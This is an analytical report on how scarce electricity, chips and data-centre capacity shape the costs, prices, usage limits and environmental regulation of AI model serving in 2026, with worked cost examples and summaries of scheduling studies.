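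Faster installation is also ambiguous evidence about which input is scarce. Hood said in July 2026 that Microsoft had shortened the time needed to install new processors and had quickly sold the extra capacity. That would raise revenue whether the company was short of chips or data halls, because chips generate no revenue until they are running.

Prices help identify the scarce input when they show who collects the extra money that scarcity generates. Suppose a running GPU rents for $4 an hour, while the chip costs its owner $1 an hour at normal prices and the building and electricity cost 50 cents. The remaining $2.50 is a return to whatever is scarce. If chip and memory makers can raise their prices enough to collect most of it, chips or memory are the scarce input, whereas if owners of data centers with power can do so, it is power or buildings.

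By this test, the evidence for a memory and component shortage in 2026 is fairly good. Amazon expects higher component prices to cost it an extra $20 billion, about 9% of its capital spending for the year. The comparable figure for power would be the premium the same companies pay for a site with a live power connection over a similar site without one.

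## What scarce power does to prices and access

A company that runs short of electricity still pays very little for what it uses, but it loses more from the requests it has to turn away. It can respond by charging more, limiting use or moving people to smaller models, and each affects different users.

### The electricity in a million tokens

An output token that takes 1 joule at the accelerator takes about 1.7 joules including overheads, at the ratio Google's researchers calculated. A million such tokens use 0.47 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which cost just under 4 cents at 8 cents per kWh.

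Customers pay far more than that. The prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The price of Kimi K2.6 comes from Epoch AI, and the price of GPT-6 Luna, a small model, comes from another OpenAI price list.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Electricity as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 0.1% |
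| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | 0.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (May 2026) | $4 | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.98 off-peak, $3.96 peak | 1.9%, 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.66 off-peak, $1.32 peak | 5.7%, 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 7.6% |

The table uses the same energy per token for every model. Small models usually need less, so the shares for the cheapest ones are probably too high. The table also leaves out what customers pay for their prompts.

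Electricity can't explain an 80-fold range in prices. To explain the gap between $40 and 50 cents, producing a token with the more expensive model would have to take almost 1,800 joules more. That is about 30 times what Luo and colleagues measured for a coding agent running alone on a server. The position paper on energy-to-token production is right to treat the range in prices as a reason to study energy rather than as evidence of what a token costs to produce.

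### What a megawatt earns

At 1.7 joules per token, one megawatt (MW) produces about 588,000 tokens per second, or 18.6 trillion a year. At $5 per million, a price between those of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-6.2 Sol, those tokens would sell for about $93 million, and the electricity would cost $0.7 million.

The operator also has to pay for chips and a building. A megawatt can run about 535 GB200s, using SemiAnalysis' all-in figure of 1.87 kilowatts each. At $40,000 each, spread over five years, the chips cost $4.3 million a year. If the building and its electrical equipment cost another $15 million and last 15 years, they add $1 million a year. The last column assumes that the operator sells half the tokens the site could produce, the middle of the position paper's range for utilisation.

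| One megawatt for one year | Full use | Half use |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at $5 per million tokens | $93 million | $46 million |
| Chips | $4.3 million | $4.3 million |
| Building | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Electricity | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Left over | $87 million | $40 million |

The amount left over is an upper bound on the scarcity value of one more megawatt, because it also has to cover staff, interest and the training of new models, and part of it may come from having a model that competitors can't match.

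The result depends heavily on the price. At 66 cents per million tokens, DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4-Flash, the half-used megawatt would bring in $6.1 million and barely cover its costs.

The example's cost estimate may also be too low. At half use it comes to about 65 cents per million tokens, but Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost at $4. If that guess is right, the example leaves out large costs or assumes too many tokens per megawatt. At a cost of $4 per million tokens, the half-used megawatt would leave about $9 million after costs, down from $40 million but still 13 times its electricity bill.

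These figures are for an operator that can buy new chips. An operator with chips in storage, as Microsoft had in 2025, would gain more from the extra power because it has already paid for them.

### How a small cost can limit output

Doubling the price of electricity adds 4 cents to the cost of a million tokens, so an operator that sells them for $5 has almost no reason to use less electricity. But a site with a 100 MW connection can't draw 101 MW at any price. When demand exceeds what the site can serve with that power, the operator has to charge more for tokens or decide who gets them.

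*TokenPowerBench* describes electricity as the largest part of a language-model service's ongoing operating cost, citing Microsoft's sustainability report. In the megawatt example, electricity is only 12% of the yearly cost, while chips are 72%. Both can be true if "operating cost" means the cash a company spends to run equipment it already owns. Electricity may well be the largest item in that spending, although staff and maintenance would also count.

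*TokenPowerBench* contrasts training, as a one-off capital expense, with inference, as a continuous operating expense. This is a misleading guide to what a token costs, because inference also needs chips that someone has to buy and replace. Company accounts treat the yearly loss in value of those chips as an operating expense. A company that rents its computing pays for chips, building and electricity in one bill, which is also an operating expense. In the example, halving the price of electricity would cut the total cost by only 6%.

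Power also has capital costs. The position paper associates chips with capital spending and power with operating spending, but an operator that wants more power may first have to pay for a substation, a power line or its own turbines.

### Higher prices and paid waiting

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for cheap models, made the clearest price rise of 2026. On 16 August, it raised the price of a million output tokens on V4-Flash from 28 cents to $1.32 at peak times and 66 cents off-peak, as Rai reports in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). The price for V4-Pro rose from 87 cents to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 off-peak. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". DeepSeek (2026) also presented the off-peak rate as a way to make scheduling more flexible.

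Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. In Beijing, those are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., which is the working day apart from a two-hour lunch break. The higher rate applies for only 35 of the week's 168 hours, but even the off-peak rate is more than double the old price.

Prices for the strongest American models fell instead. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $50 for its predecessor, and OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In May, Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, but that has not happened so far in these list prices. A newer model may use more or fewer tokens for the same task, so the price of a finished task could have changed differently.

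The same model can also have very different prices depending on how long the customer will wait. OpenAI lists these for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Batch | $20 |
| Background, finished within 8 hours | $24 |
| Background, finished within 2 hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

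A customer who can wait two hours saves $12, and one who can wait eight saves $16. Saved electricity can't account for these discounts, because the whole electricity bill is about 4 cents. The value of capacity at busy times better explains them, since a flexible deadline lets OpenAI do the work when machines would otherwise be idle.

Energy accounts for little of the premium for speed either. In the worked example for one rack, a token took 10.9 joules near the rack's top speed. That is about 24 cents of electricity per million tokens, while fast mode adds $40 to the price of the same number. Most of the extra cost comes from using the same equipment to serve fewer users, though the premium also reflects what customers will pay.

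### Usage limits and smaller models

Companies have often limited use before raising prices. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the supply of computing for AI, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that companies prefer limits because everybody can still use the product. Limits also suit flat-rate subscriptions, because someone who uses an AI service ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee.

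Such limits can change quickly. In late March 2026, Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and some reported reaching a five-hour limit in 20 minutes. The company also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, it had lowered its model's default thinking setting.

On 6 May, Anthropic reversed part of this. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it announced that it was doubling the five-hour limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, and removing the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers. It had agreed to take all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the deal was meant to raise subscribers'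 limits.

OpenAI lifted its five-hour usage limit in July and restored it on 25 August for Plus subscribers using its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reports that the limit was meant to help OpenAI manage its computing resources, and that it did not apply to the more expensive Pro plans. Plus subscribers who reach the limit can wait or buy credits, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*.

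Allowances also encourage people to use smaller models. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber using these tools can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, about 70 times as many.

In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the standard model for free users and subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan, and gave them unlimited text chats. It also gave them a button that lets the model spend more time on hard questions. The Decoder describes this as more chats with a weaker model, and points out that smaller models usually make more mistakes.

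A company can also drop a whole product. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its video generator. City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens* reports that the company wanted to shift resources to other priorities and also cited limits on computing capacity. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "hard choices" about where to use that capacity.

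### Whether power caused the limits

In their explanations, the companies refer to resources or computing capacity, which could mean chips, memory, buildings or power. Peak-hour rules don't show which of these is short, because a surge in requests can use up any of them. A shortage on the electric grid would be easier to recognise if prices rose on hot afternoons or in particular regions, but DeepSeek's timetable follows office hours and is the same in every season.

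Limited chip supply probably contributed more to DeepSeek's price rise than electricity did, since Chinese operators have ample power but less access to advanced accelerators. But the rise may have had little to do with scarcity of either kind. Rai reports that DeepSeek was raising a large sum of money and preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to seek higher revenue.

The best evidence that a capacity shortage caused usage limits comes from Anthropic, which loosened its limits as it announced new capacity. Its deal with SpaceX covers more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 1.36 kW per GPU, which is almost exactly SemiAnalysis' all-in figure for the H100. The chips already had a building and power, so the deal can't show whether Anthropic had been short of chips, buildings or power.

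Computing for customers is also scarce partly because companies choose to use it for other work. Heim cites reports that about 60% of computing at AI companies went to research and development. A company with that split could increase its serving capacity by more than a third by moving a quarter of its research computing to customers. Users would get higher limits, but the company's next models would probably arrive later.

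Heim thinks the supply of chips may be the hardest to expand. Alderson, who blogs about AI computing, has heard that shortages of plumbing parts and skilled workers also delayed the installation of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which need liquid cooling. This account is second-hand, but such a delay could prevent a site from serving anyone even if it had both chips and electricity.

Some reductions in how much subscribers can use may not come from a shortage. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that in December 2026 OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex, and that subscribers could use up the shared allowance as much as 40% faster with GPT-6.2. An OpenAI manager called the old calculation a "billing mistake". A few days later, subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan complained that their quotas had dropped by about 40%. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* attributes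 the drop partly to background safety checks.

### Free users and small firms

When capacity is scarce, a free answer costs the company the revenue it could have earned by selling the same machine time. At 1.7 joules per token, a 500-token answer uses about 0.002 cents of electricity. At $5 per million tokens, it would sell for 0.25 cents. A billion free answers a day would therefore cost about $19,000 in electricity and $2.5 million in lost sales.

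A small default model reduces that loss without turning people away. In August, free ChatGPT users got lower-quality answers but more text chats. How much the lower quality matters depends on how fast small models improve. If they catch up with today's best models as quickly as Epoch AI expects, free users will get better answers each year, even as they fall behind paying users.

Subscribers can avoid part of the shortage by paying more. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and only the most expensive includes Ultrafast.

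Small firms are more exposed to sudden price changes because they usually buy tokens at list price. A firm that used a billion V4-Flash output tokens a month paid $280 before August. It now pays between $660 and $1,320, depending on the time of day. It can move document processing to off-peak hours, but not live customer service in China. A similar firm in New York would pay the off-peak rate throughout its working day, because DeepSeek's peak hours fall in the American evening and night.

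Some developers who had built products on flat-rate subscriptions lost that option when Anthropic blocked outside tools. Very large buyers have more choices. Anthropic, for example, could respond to its own shortage by taking over an entire data centre.

Alderson argues that off-peak discounts and time limits can help only until machines are busy around the clock. If demand keeps growing after that, companies will have to raise prices. The firms that earn the least from each token would be the most likely to stop buying, however valuable their work is to the people they serve.

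### Countries with weak grids

People in a country with a weak grid can still use AI by sending prompts to data centres in America or Europe, and they can pay the same list price as anyone else. That price takes a larger share of a lower income, but this would be true even if electricity were plentiful.

A country's power grid matters more when the law or a customer's policy requires data to stay in that country. Anthropic says customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need local infrastructure. Where OpenAI offers regional processing, it charges a modest premium of 10% on its recent models.

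A country that can't supply tens of megawatts without interruption is unlikely to attract a large site. Anthropic says it will add capacity in democratic countries whose laws support investment on this scale and where its facilities and supply chain would be secure. Its agreement with Amazon includes more inference in Asia and Europe. A hospital in a country without such a site may have no access to the strongest models at any price if its records must stay in the country. Distance is also a disadvantage for live voice, because network delay uses up part of the 200 milliseconds before a pause becomes noticeable.

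### Running a model at home

A model on a person's own computer has no usage limits and needs no data-centre power, but it usually takes more energy per token. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, uses Apple's measurements of its Mac Studio desktop. With the M5 Ultra chip, it draws about 300 watts at peak and generates 19.7 tokens per second with a 27-billion-weight model, so it uses at most about 15 joules per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes about 2 watt-hours, six times OpenAI's figure for an average ChatGPT query.

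This is an upper limit, because average power is lower than peak power. The model also used 16-bit numbers, and Adolf estimates that a 4-bit version would use a quarter to a third of the energy, or 4 to 5 joules.

The server that Luo and colleagues tested also ran a model with 27 billion weights, and used 0.92 joules per token under heavy load. The average site overhead in the Uptime Institute's survey raises that to 1.4 joules, about a third of the estimate for the 4-bit Mac. But the data centre loses this advantage when a server has only one user. When it processed one mathematics problem at a time, the server used 29.8 joules per token, about twice the Mac's upper limit.

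About 30,000 of these desktops would have to run continuously to generate as many tokens as 1 MW supports in the earlier example, and they could draw up to 9 MW. They would be spread over many homes and offices, so no single site would need a new high-voltage connection. Local models can therefore relieve a shortage of data-centre power even though they increase total electricity use.

Desktops that run large models help less with a shortage of memory than with a shortage of power, because they also need a lot of memory. Heim points out that AI chips take a growing share of the memory supply, which raises the price of consumer devices.

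For a home user, electricity can be a large part of the cost. Running all year, the Mac would generate about 620 million tokens and use up to 2,600 kWh. At 30 cents per kWh, that much electricity would cost about $790, while DeepSeek charges about $410 for the same number of V4-Flash tokens off-peak. A 4-bit version of the model that generated three times as many tokens would save about $440 a year over DeepSeek's price, before counting the cost of the computer. Most people would use the machine for only an hour or two a day and save much less.

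Speed restricts which models are practical. On the M5 Ultra, a 128-billion-weight model generates only 7.7 tokens per second. That is slightly faster than average reading speed, but readers begin to notice interruptions below 12 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models run faster. Alderson found one of them, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, impressive for programming on a personal computer but not quite good enough to replace an online service.

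Local models make most sense for people who need privacy, work offline or want protection against sudden price rises and limits. They are a poor solution to a weak national grid, because a desktop without backup power stops working in a power cut, while a charged phone can still reach a server abroad as long as the mobile network stays on.

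## Environmental policy when power is the limit

Using less energy per token reduces electricity use only at a site that already serves all its users. A site that is short of power serves more users instead and draws as much power as before.

Suppose a site with a 10 MW limit cuts its energy per token from 2 joules to 1. The effect depends on how many tokens users want:

| Tokens wanted per second | Tokens served, before and after | Power drawn, before and after |
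|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4 million, 4 million | 8 MW, 4 MW |
| 7 million | 5 million, 7 million | 10 MW, 7 MW |
| 12 million | 5 million, 10 million | 10 MW, 10 MW |

In the middle row, halving the energy per token cuts power by only 30%, because part of the saving goes to serving users the site previously turned away. In the bottom row, users get twice as many tokens and the power stations burn as much fuel as before.

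A policy can act on energy per token, on total power or on the source of the power, and the effect of each depends on whether users are waiting:

| Policy | Acts on | Site short of power | Site that already serves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency labels and energy disclosure | Energy per token | More tokens, same energy | Less energy |
| Limits on cooling and other overhead | Energy per token, through PUE | More tokens, same energy | Less energy |
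| Building pauses and connection limits | Total power | No growth, and work may move elsewhere | No effect until demand grows |
| Charges for grid upgrades | Who pays for total power | Little change in energy | Little change in energy |
| Cleaner electricity | Source of power | Lower emissions | Lower emissions |

### Disclosure rules and labels

In the European Union, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year on their energy and water use, the heat they reuse and their share of renewable energy, along with other data. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 created this duty, and a European Commission regulation of March 2024 set the details. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. The regulation is the first phase of a common rating scheme for data centres.

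These indicators cover the building and its power supply but not the number of tokens produced. A site with nearly idle accelerators could report the same PUE as one whose accelerators are fully used. Lowering PUE also saves no energy at a site short of power. With a 100 MW connection, lowering PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the power available for computing from 67 to 83 MW, but the site still draws 100 MW. The renewable share is more useful here because it describes where the power comes from.

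The EU AI Act deals with models instead of buildings. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, or to estimate it from the computing resources used if they do not know the figure. They must give the document to the EU's AI Office on request, but they need not publish it. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most freely licensed open models are exempt, but this matters less because outsiders can measure their energy use. The Act does not set a batch size or speed for measuring inference, so two developers' figures may not be comparable.

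Efficiency labels are voluntary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched the AI Energy Score with several partners in February 2025. It rates models from one to five stars based on the GPU energy they use on standard tasks. The main objection is that it measures energy use at a batch size of 1, whereas commercial servers process many requests together.

Testing models without batching for an energy label can change their ranking as well as their energy totals. In tests by Ma, Afzal and colleagues, batching cut energy per token by a factor about three times as large for dense models as for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model that uses three times as much energy as a mixture-of-experts model in the label's test might therefore use about the same amount on a busy server. The label is a better guide for a single user running a model on one machine.

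A label could instead fix the response speed and let the batch grow as large as that speed permits. Shi and Ding (2026) take this approach in *BIRDS*, a study of damage to ecosystems. Their unit is one completed request that meets limits on both the time to first token and the time per output token. They measure each model at the highest throughput that still meets those limits, which is close to how a commercial operator would want to run it.

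### Rules for connecting large users

In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting users of more than 20 MW to the grid. Under the proposal, these users would pay for all the network upgrades they need. Those that agreed to cut their use on request would have their connection requests studied faster.

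Most of Texas has a separate grid, and a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, covers new users of 75 MW or more. They must disclose duplicate requests for service and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. Those that connect after 2025 must also accept power cuts during grid emergencies.

Gillett complains that grid operators assess projects under rigid conditions and give them no credit for covering their own needs for short periods. Rules that reward flexibility would address this, but connecting flexible users faster is mainly a way to build more data centres on the same grid. It lowers demand in the hours when the grid is most strained and allows higher energy use in all the others, so the effect on emissions depends on which power stations supply those other hours.

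### Building pauses in 2026

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to impose a statewide pause on large data centres, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stops discretionary state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. News reports give its length as up to a year, but the law firm Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

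According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, the order exempts projects whose state applications were already complete and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and it does not affect local permits. It also exempts any site below 50 MW. If every prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, Google's figure for its median text prompt, a site just under that threshold could answer almost 5 billion prompts a day. The pause therefore restricts training more than inference, because companies want very large sites for training but can spread inference over smaller ones.

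New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that would impose a one-year pause on state permits for data centres of 20 MW or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). The Alliance for Green Economy, a campaign group, called Governor Hochul's order a necessary first step and urged her to sign the bill too (*Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits*).

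Texas followed on a much larger scale on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, and barred any from moving forward until the audit was complete. ERCOT had requests for more than 474 GW, over five times its record peak demand, and about 90% of that was for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). That is about 427 GW, nearly eight times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025, so developers can't be planning to build more than a fraction of it.

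An audit that removed speculative requests could help the serious projects behind them in the queue, but in the short run it delayed those projects too. Kelemen reports in *Texas halts data center approvals, orders audit* that ERCOT postponed its "Batch Zero" study, which was to plan transmission for the first group of large users. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) says that about 300 large data centres could be delayed and that the directive left out many other projects.

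A pause that applies only to grid connections gives developers a reason to burn gas on site instead. Governor Abbott partly removed that incentive on 21 September by ordering the state's environmental regulator to pause permits for all data centres. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* that this pause lasts until ERCOT and two state agencies have the information they need.

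Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature protects Texans. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she accuses the companies of "guzzling up" water and electricity while residents have no say. She wants laws requiring them to hire union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements. About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned for the United States is due to go to Texas, according to CNN figures that Bickerton cites. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says its members will keep building there, and President Trump says he will work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

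Elsewhere, most restrictions come from counties and towns, such as Larimer County, Colorado, which has a temporary pause. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centres by July. Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

A pause on new data centers limits total power use, so efficiency gains can't undo its effect within the area it covers. Existing sites there can still serve more people by using less energy per token. But developers can move projects elsewhere. If a site planned for New York goes to a state that burns more coal, the pause protects New York's grid and water but raises emissions. If other regions are also full and the project can't move, total energy use falls and some users wait longer or pay more.

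### Who pays for the grid

Residents worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills. Utilities and developers often reply that a large new customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed cost of the network. Either can be right, depending on what network upgrades cost and who pays for them.

Suppose a region's network costs $1 billion a year and customers use 50 terawatt-hours (TWh). Each kilowatt-hour then carries 2 cents of network cost, and a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year pays $200 towards the network. New data centres plan to use another 10 TWh. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a real network:

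| What happens | Shared network cost | Energy that shares it | Household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centres | $1.0 billion | 50 TWh | $200 |
| Upgrades cost $100 million a year and everyone shares them | $1.1 billion | 60 TWh | $183 |
| Upgrades cost $400 million a year and everyone shares them | $1.4 billion | 60 TWh | $233 |
| Upgrades cost $400 million a year and the data centres pay for them | $1.0 billion | 60 TWh | $167 |
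| Upgrades cost $400 million a year and the data centres never open | $1.4 billion | 50 TWh | $280 |

The outcome in the last row is the worst for households, and it is why utilities want deposits or long contracts before they build. Inflated queues make it more likely.

Abbott's June 2026 order, which aims for the fourth row, told Texas's utility commission to make data centres pay in full for the infrastructure that serves them, according to North Channel Star's *Abbott pauses Texas data center projects pending state audit* (2026). New York's plans also include developer contributions to grid upgrades and a review of developers' tax incentives, Data Center Watch reports.

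Data centres can afford such charges. In the example, $400 million spread over 10 TWh is 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 1.7 joules per token, that adds about 2 cents to the cost of a million tokens, which sell for $4 to $40 on many of the larger models. Making developers pay therefore protects households well but does little to reduce energy use, because hardly any user would notice the difference in price.

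Even if data centres pay for wires, electricity prices rise for everyone when demand grows faster than generating capacity. Abbott promised to work with lawmakers on a rule requiring data centres to add to the state's generating capacity. Such a rule would hold down electricity prices if the new plants ran when demand was highest. Its effect on emissions would depend on whether developers chose gas, nuclear or renewables with storage.

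### Requests that can give way

An operator can relieve the grid by delaying requests, by answering them more slowly, by sending them to another region or by giving them to a smaller model. All but the last use up slack in the latency target. Some work has hours of slack and some has almost none:

| Work | Delay it | Slow it | Move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight batch jobs | By hours | Yes | Anywhere the data may legally go |
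| Unattended coding agents | By minutes | Yes | Yes, though the new site must rebuild the cache |
| Chat | By about a second | To roughly 12 tokens per second | To another region, if the network delay fits |
| Live voice | No | Only if the model replies without reasoning | Only to a nearby site |
| Robot control | No | No | Rarely |

Live voice processing can't be moved between most regions because they are too far apart. *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) uses measured network delays of 85 to 280 milliseconds (ms) between regions. That delay alone could use up the 200 ms that live voice allows.

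Grid operators already pay for flexibility. Google reported in March 2026 that it had contracts with American utilities to cut up to 1 GW of data-centre demand when the utilities need it, according to *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Much of that kind of flexibility comes from delaying work that can wait. The paper examines how much power a site could save during a shortage if it had to answer every request immediately.

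### Switching to a smaller model

Many questions do not need the largest model. When the grid is short of power, an operator can send some of these questions to a smaller model and leave part of the large model's hardware idle.

Patel and colleagues first tested formulas for speed and power on real GPUs, using models with 1 to 70 billion weights. For small groups of models, their estimates of how much routing could change power use differed from measurements by about 2.8% on average. They then simulated a site with 10,000 H100s, three quarters of them running Llama 3.1 70B and the rest running a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. By their figures, each GPU handles about 1.75 requests per second with the large model and 6.25 with the small one. The simulated requests followed a week of recorded chat traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

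The site drew 7.3 MW on average. If every request could be answered by either model, routing could cut that by 1.19 MW, or 16%. If only half the requests could be, the average cut would be 0.6 MW, and a cut of at least 0.32 MW would be available for 95% of the week.

The cut is small partly because much of the site's power does not depend on routing. The simulation adds a constant 300 watts per GPU for other equipment and multiplies the total by a PUE of 1.2. The constant part comes to 3.6 MW, about half the average draw. The largest cut in GPU power alone is about a third.

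In a simulated four-hour shortage, the site made 90% of the cut in its power use within about 10 seconds. The cut was not immediate because the large model had to finish the answers it had started, which averaged only 105 tokens. A reasoning response of 7,000 tokens can take several minutes to generate, so a site that serves many of them would reduce its power use more slowly.

Gradual changes in power demand are easier for the grid to handle than sudden ones. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line, about 1.5 GW of data-centre load in Northern Virginia disconnected at once, which pushed voltages above their normal range. Routing lets a site lower its power in steps while still answering all users.

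The method works least well when the grid needs it most, because the small model needs spare capacity to take on extra requests. With half the requests flexible, the available reduction in power fell to 0.49 MW in the busy evening hours. The simulated site had plenty of spare capacity, since traffic peaked at 60% of what its machines could handle, but a site with users already waiting would have less.

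The study assumes, based on earlier research, that flexible requests can go to the smaller model with no loss in answer quality, but it did not test this. An operator could also use the same routing all year to serve more people within a fixed power limit, leaving little power use to cut in an emergency.

### Keeping to an hourly energy purchase

Large users often buy electricity before they know how much they will need. Using more than they bought can be expensive, and some contracts also charge for using less. *ePACT* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller designed to match each hour's use to the amount the operator has already bought.

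The controller can change how many copies of the model accept new requests and how fast the chips run. It divides the hour into short intervals and gives each an energy target,

T = (E − M) / R

where E is the energy bought for the hour, M is the energy used so far and R is the number of intervals left. If the operator bought 600 kilojoules for six intervals and used 130 in the first, the next target is (600 − 130)/5 = 94 kilojoules. If it used only 70, the target rises to 106. Before choosing a setting, the controller checks which ones would let the current requests finish on time. Among those, it takes the one that comes closest to the target, with extra weight on whichever error costs more.

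In the day-long test, a request was on time if it finished within three times as long as it would take on an otherwise idle machine. That slack gives the controller room to slow the chips. The table shows the results for 32 Nvidia H20 GPUs over 24 hours and nearly a million requests, with energy above the commitment counting twice as much as energy below it:

| Serving method | Requests on time | Average hourly gap from the commitment | Penalty score |
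|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, all copies active | 99.5% | 11.4% | 23.6 |
| DynamoLLM, which minimises energy | 80.2% | 9.0% | 14.3 |
| ePACT | 99.5% | 2.2% | 6.2 |

The penalty was 73.8% lower than with vLLM. On H200 chips it was 75.7% lower, with an average hourly gap of 2.3%. Both day-long results were simulated from measurements of each chip, and only the one-hour tests ran on real GPUs.

The comparison with vLLM favors the controller. In one of the hour-long tests, vLLM used 17.65% more energy than the commitment on both types of chip, so the commitment was 85% of vLLM's use. Software that keeps every chip active could not have met it. For the H200 simulation, Peng and colleagues also based the commitments on vLLM's energy use on the test day, which a real buyer would not know in advance.

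In the one-hour test on the H20s, ePACT stayed within 0.09% of the fixed commitment. It used about 15% less energy than vLLM and completed almost the same share of requests on time. It used less because the commitment required it to. When use falls behind the commitment, ePACT may run more copies at higher speed to avoid a charge for underuse. Such a contract makes demand more predictable for the grid, but it can also reward an operator for using electricity it could have saved.

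### Moving requests to cleaner grids

The carbon emissions of a token depend on how the electricity is generated. Topcu and colleagues cite median emissions of 820 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for coal and 490 for natural gas, compared with less than 50 for nuclear and solar. Sending a request to a data center on a cleaner grid can therefore cut its emissions without changing the energy per token.

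The simulation covered 16 data centres in four parts of the world, with 512 A100 GPUs in total and hourly carbon data for each grid. Answers had to begin within 3 seconds, and each later token could take up to 100 ms, or 200 ms for the largest model. The baseline was a service that spread requests evenly over all its sites.

At light load, the best scheduling method cut emissions by 54 to 60%, and at most 1.3% of answers were late. At heavy load, the cleanest sites filled up, the method cut emissions by about a third at most, and up to 12.5% of requests missed a target. Across all load levels, it cut emissions by 26 to 60%, and an average of 3% of requests were late.

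A simpler rule, which sent each request to the cleanest site that seemed able to answer on time, did much worse, with up to 55% of requests missing a target. The regional schedulers all sent requests to the same clean site because it had room, and together they overloaded it. Outdated load reports had a similar effect. At moderate load, the best method kept late answers to 8.2% or less when reports arrived every two seconds, but 10.5 to 32% were late when reports arrived every five seconds.

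The savings also depend on how much the grids differ. On Llama 3.1 8B at heavy load, the best method saved 13% in the hours when the grids were most alike and 39% when they differed most. A company whose data centres are all on similar grids would gain little.

Several assumptions favour moving the work. A gap of 100 ms between tokens means 10 tokens per second, which is below the 12 or so that chat needs. A commercial service that promised 35 tokens per second would be less able to fill distant sites. The team also uses each grid's average emissions. If a grid runs mostly on hydropower but meets extra demand by burning gas, moving work there saves less than the average suggests.

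If every region is short of power, the clean sites have no spare capacity, so routing work to them saves little carbon. New clean generation would then cut emissions more than routing. Operators can still reduce emissions from overnight jobs by holding them until wind or solar output is high, which they can't do with a chat.

### Effects beyond carbon

The lowest-carbon grid may not be the least harmful. Shi and Ding estimate the damage to ecosystems from serving language models, including the effects of climate change, water use, acid pollution and ozone. More than 95% of the estimated damage came from running the hardware rather than making, transporting or discarding it. They measured the electricity used by GPU boards but not by the rest of the server.

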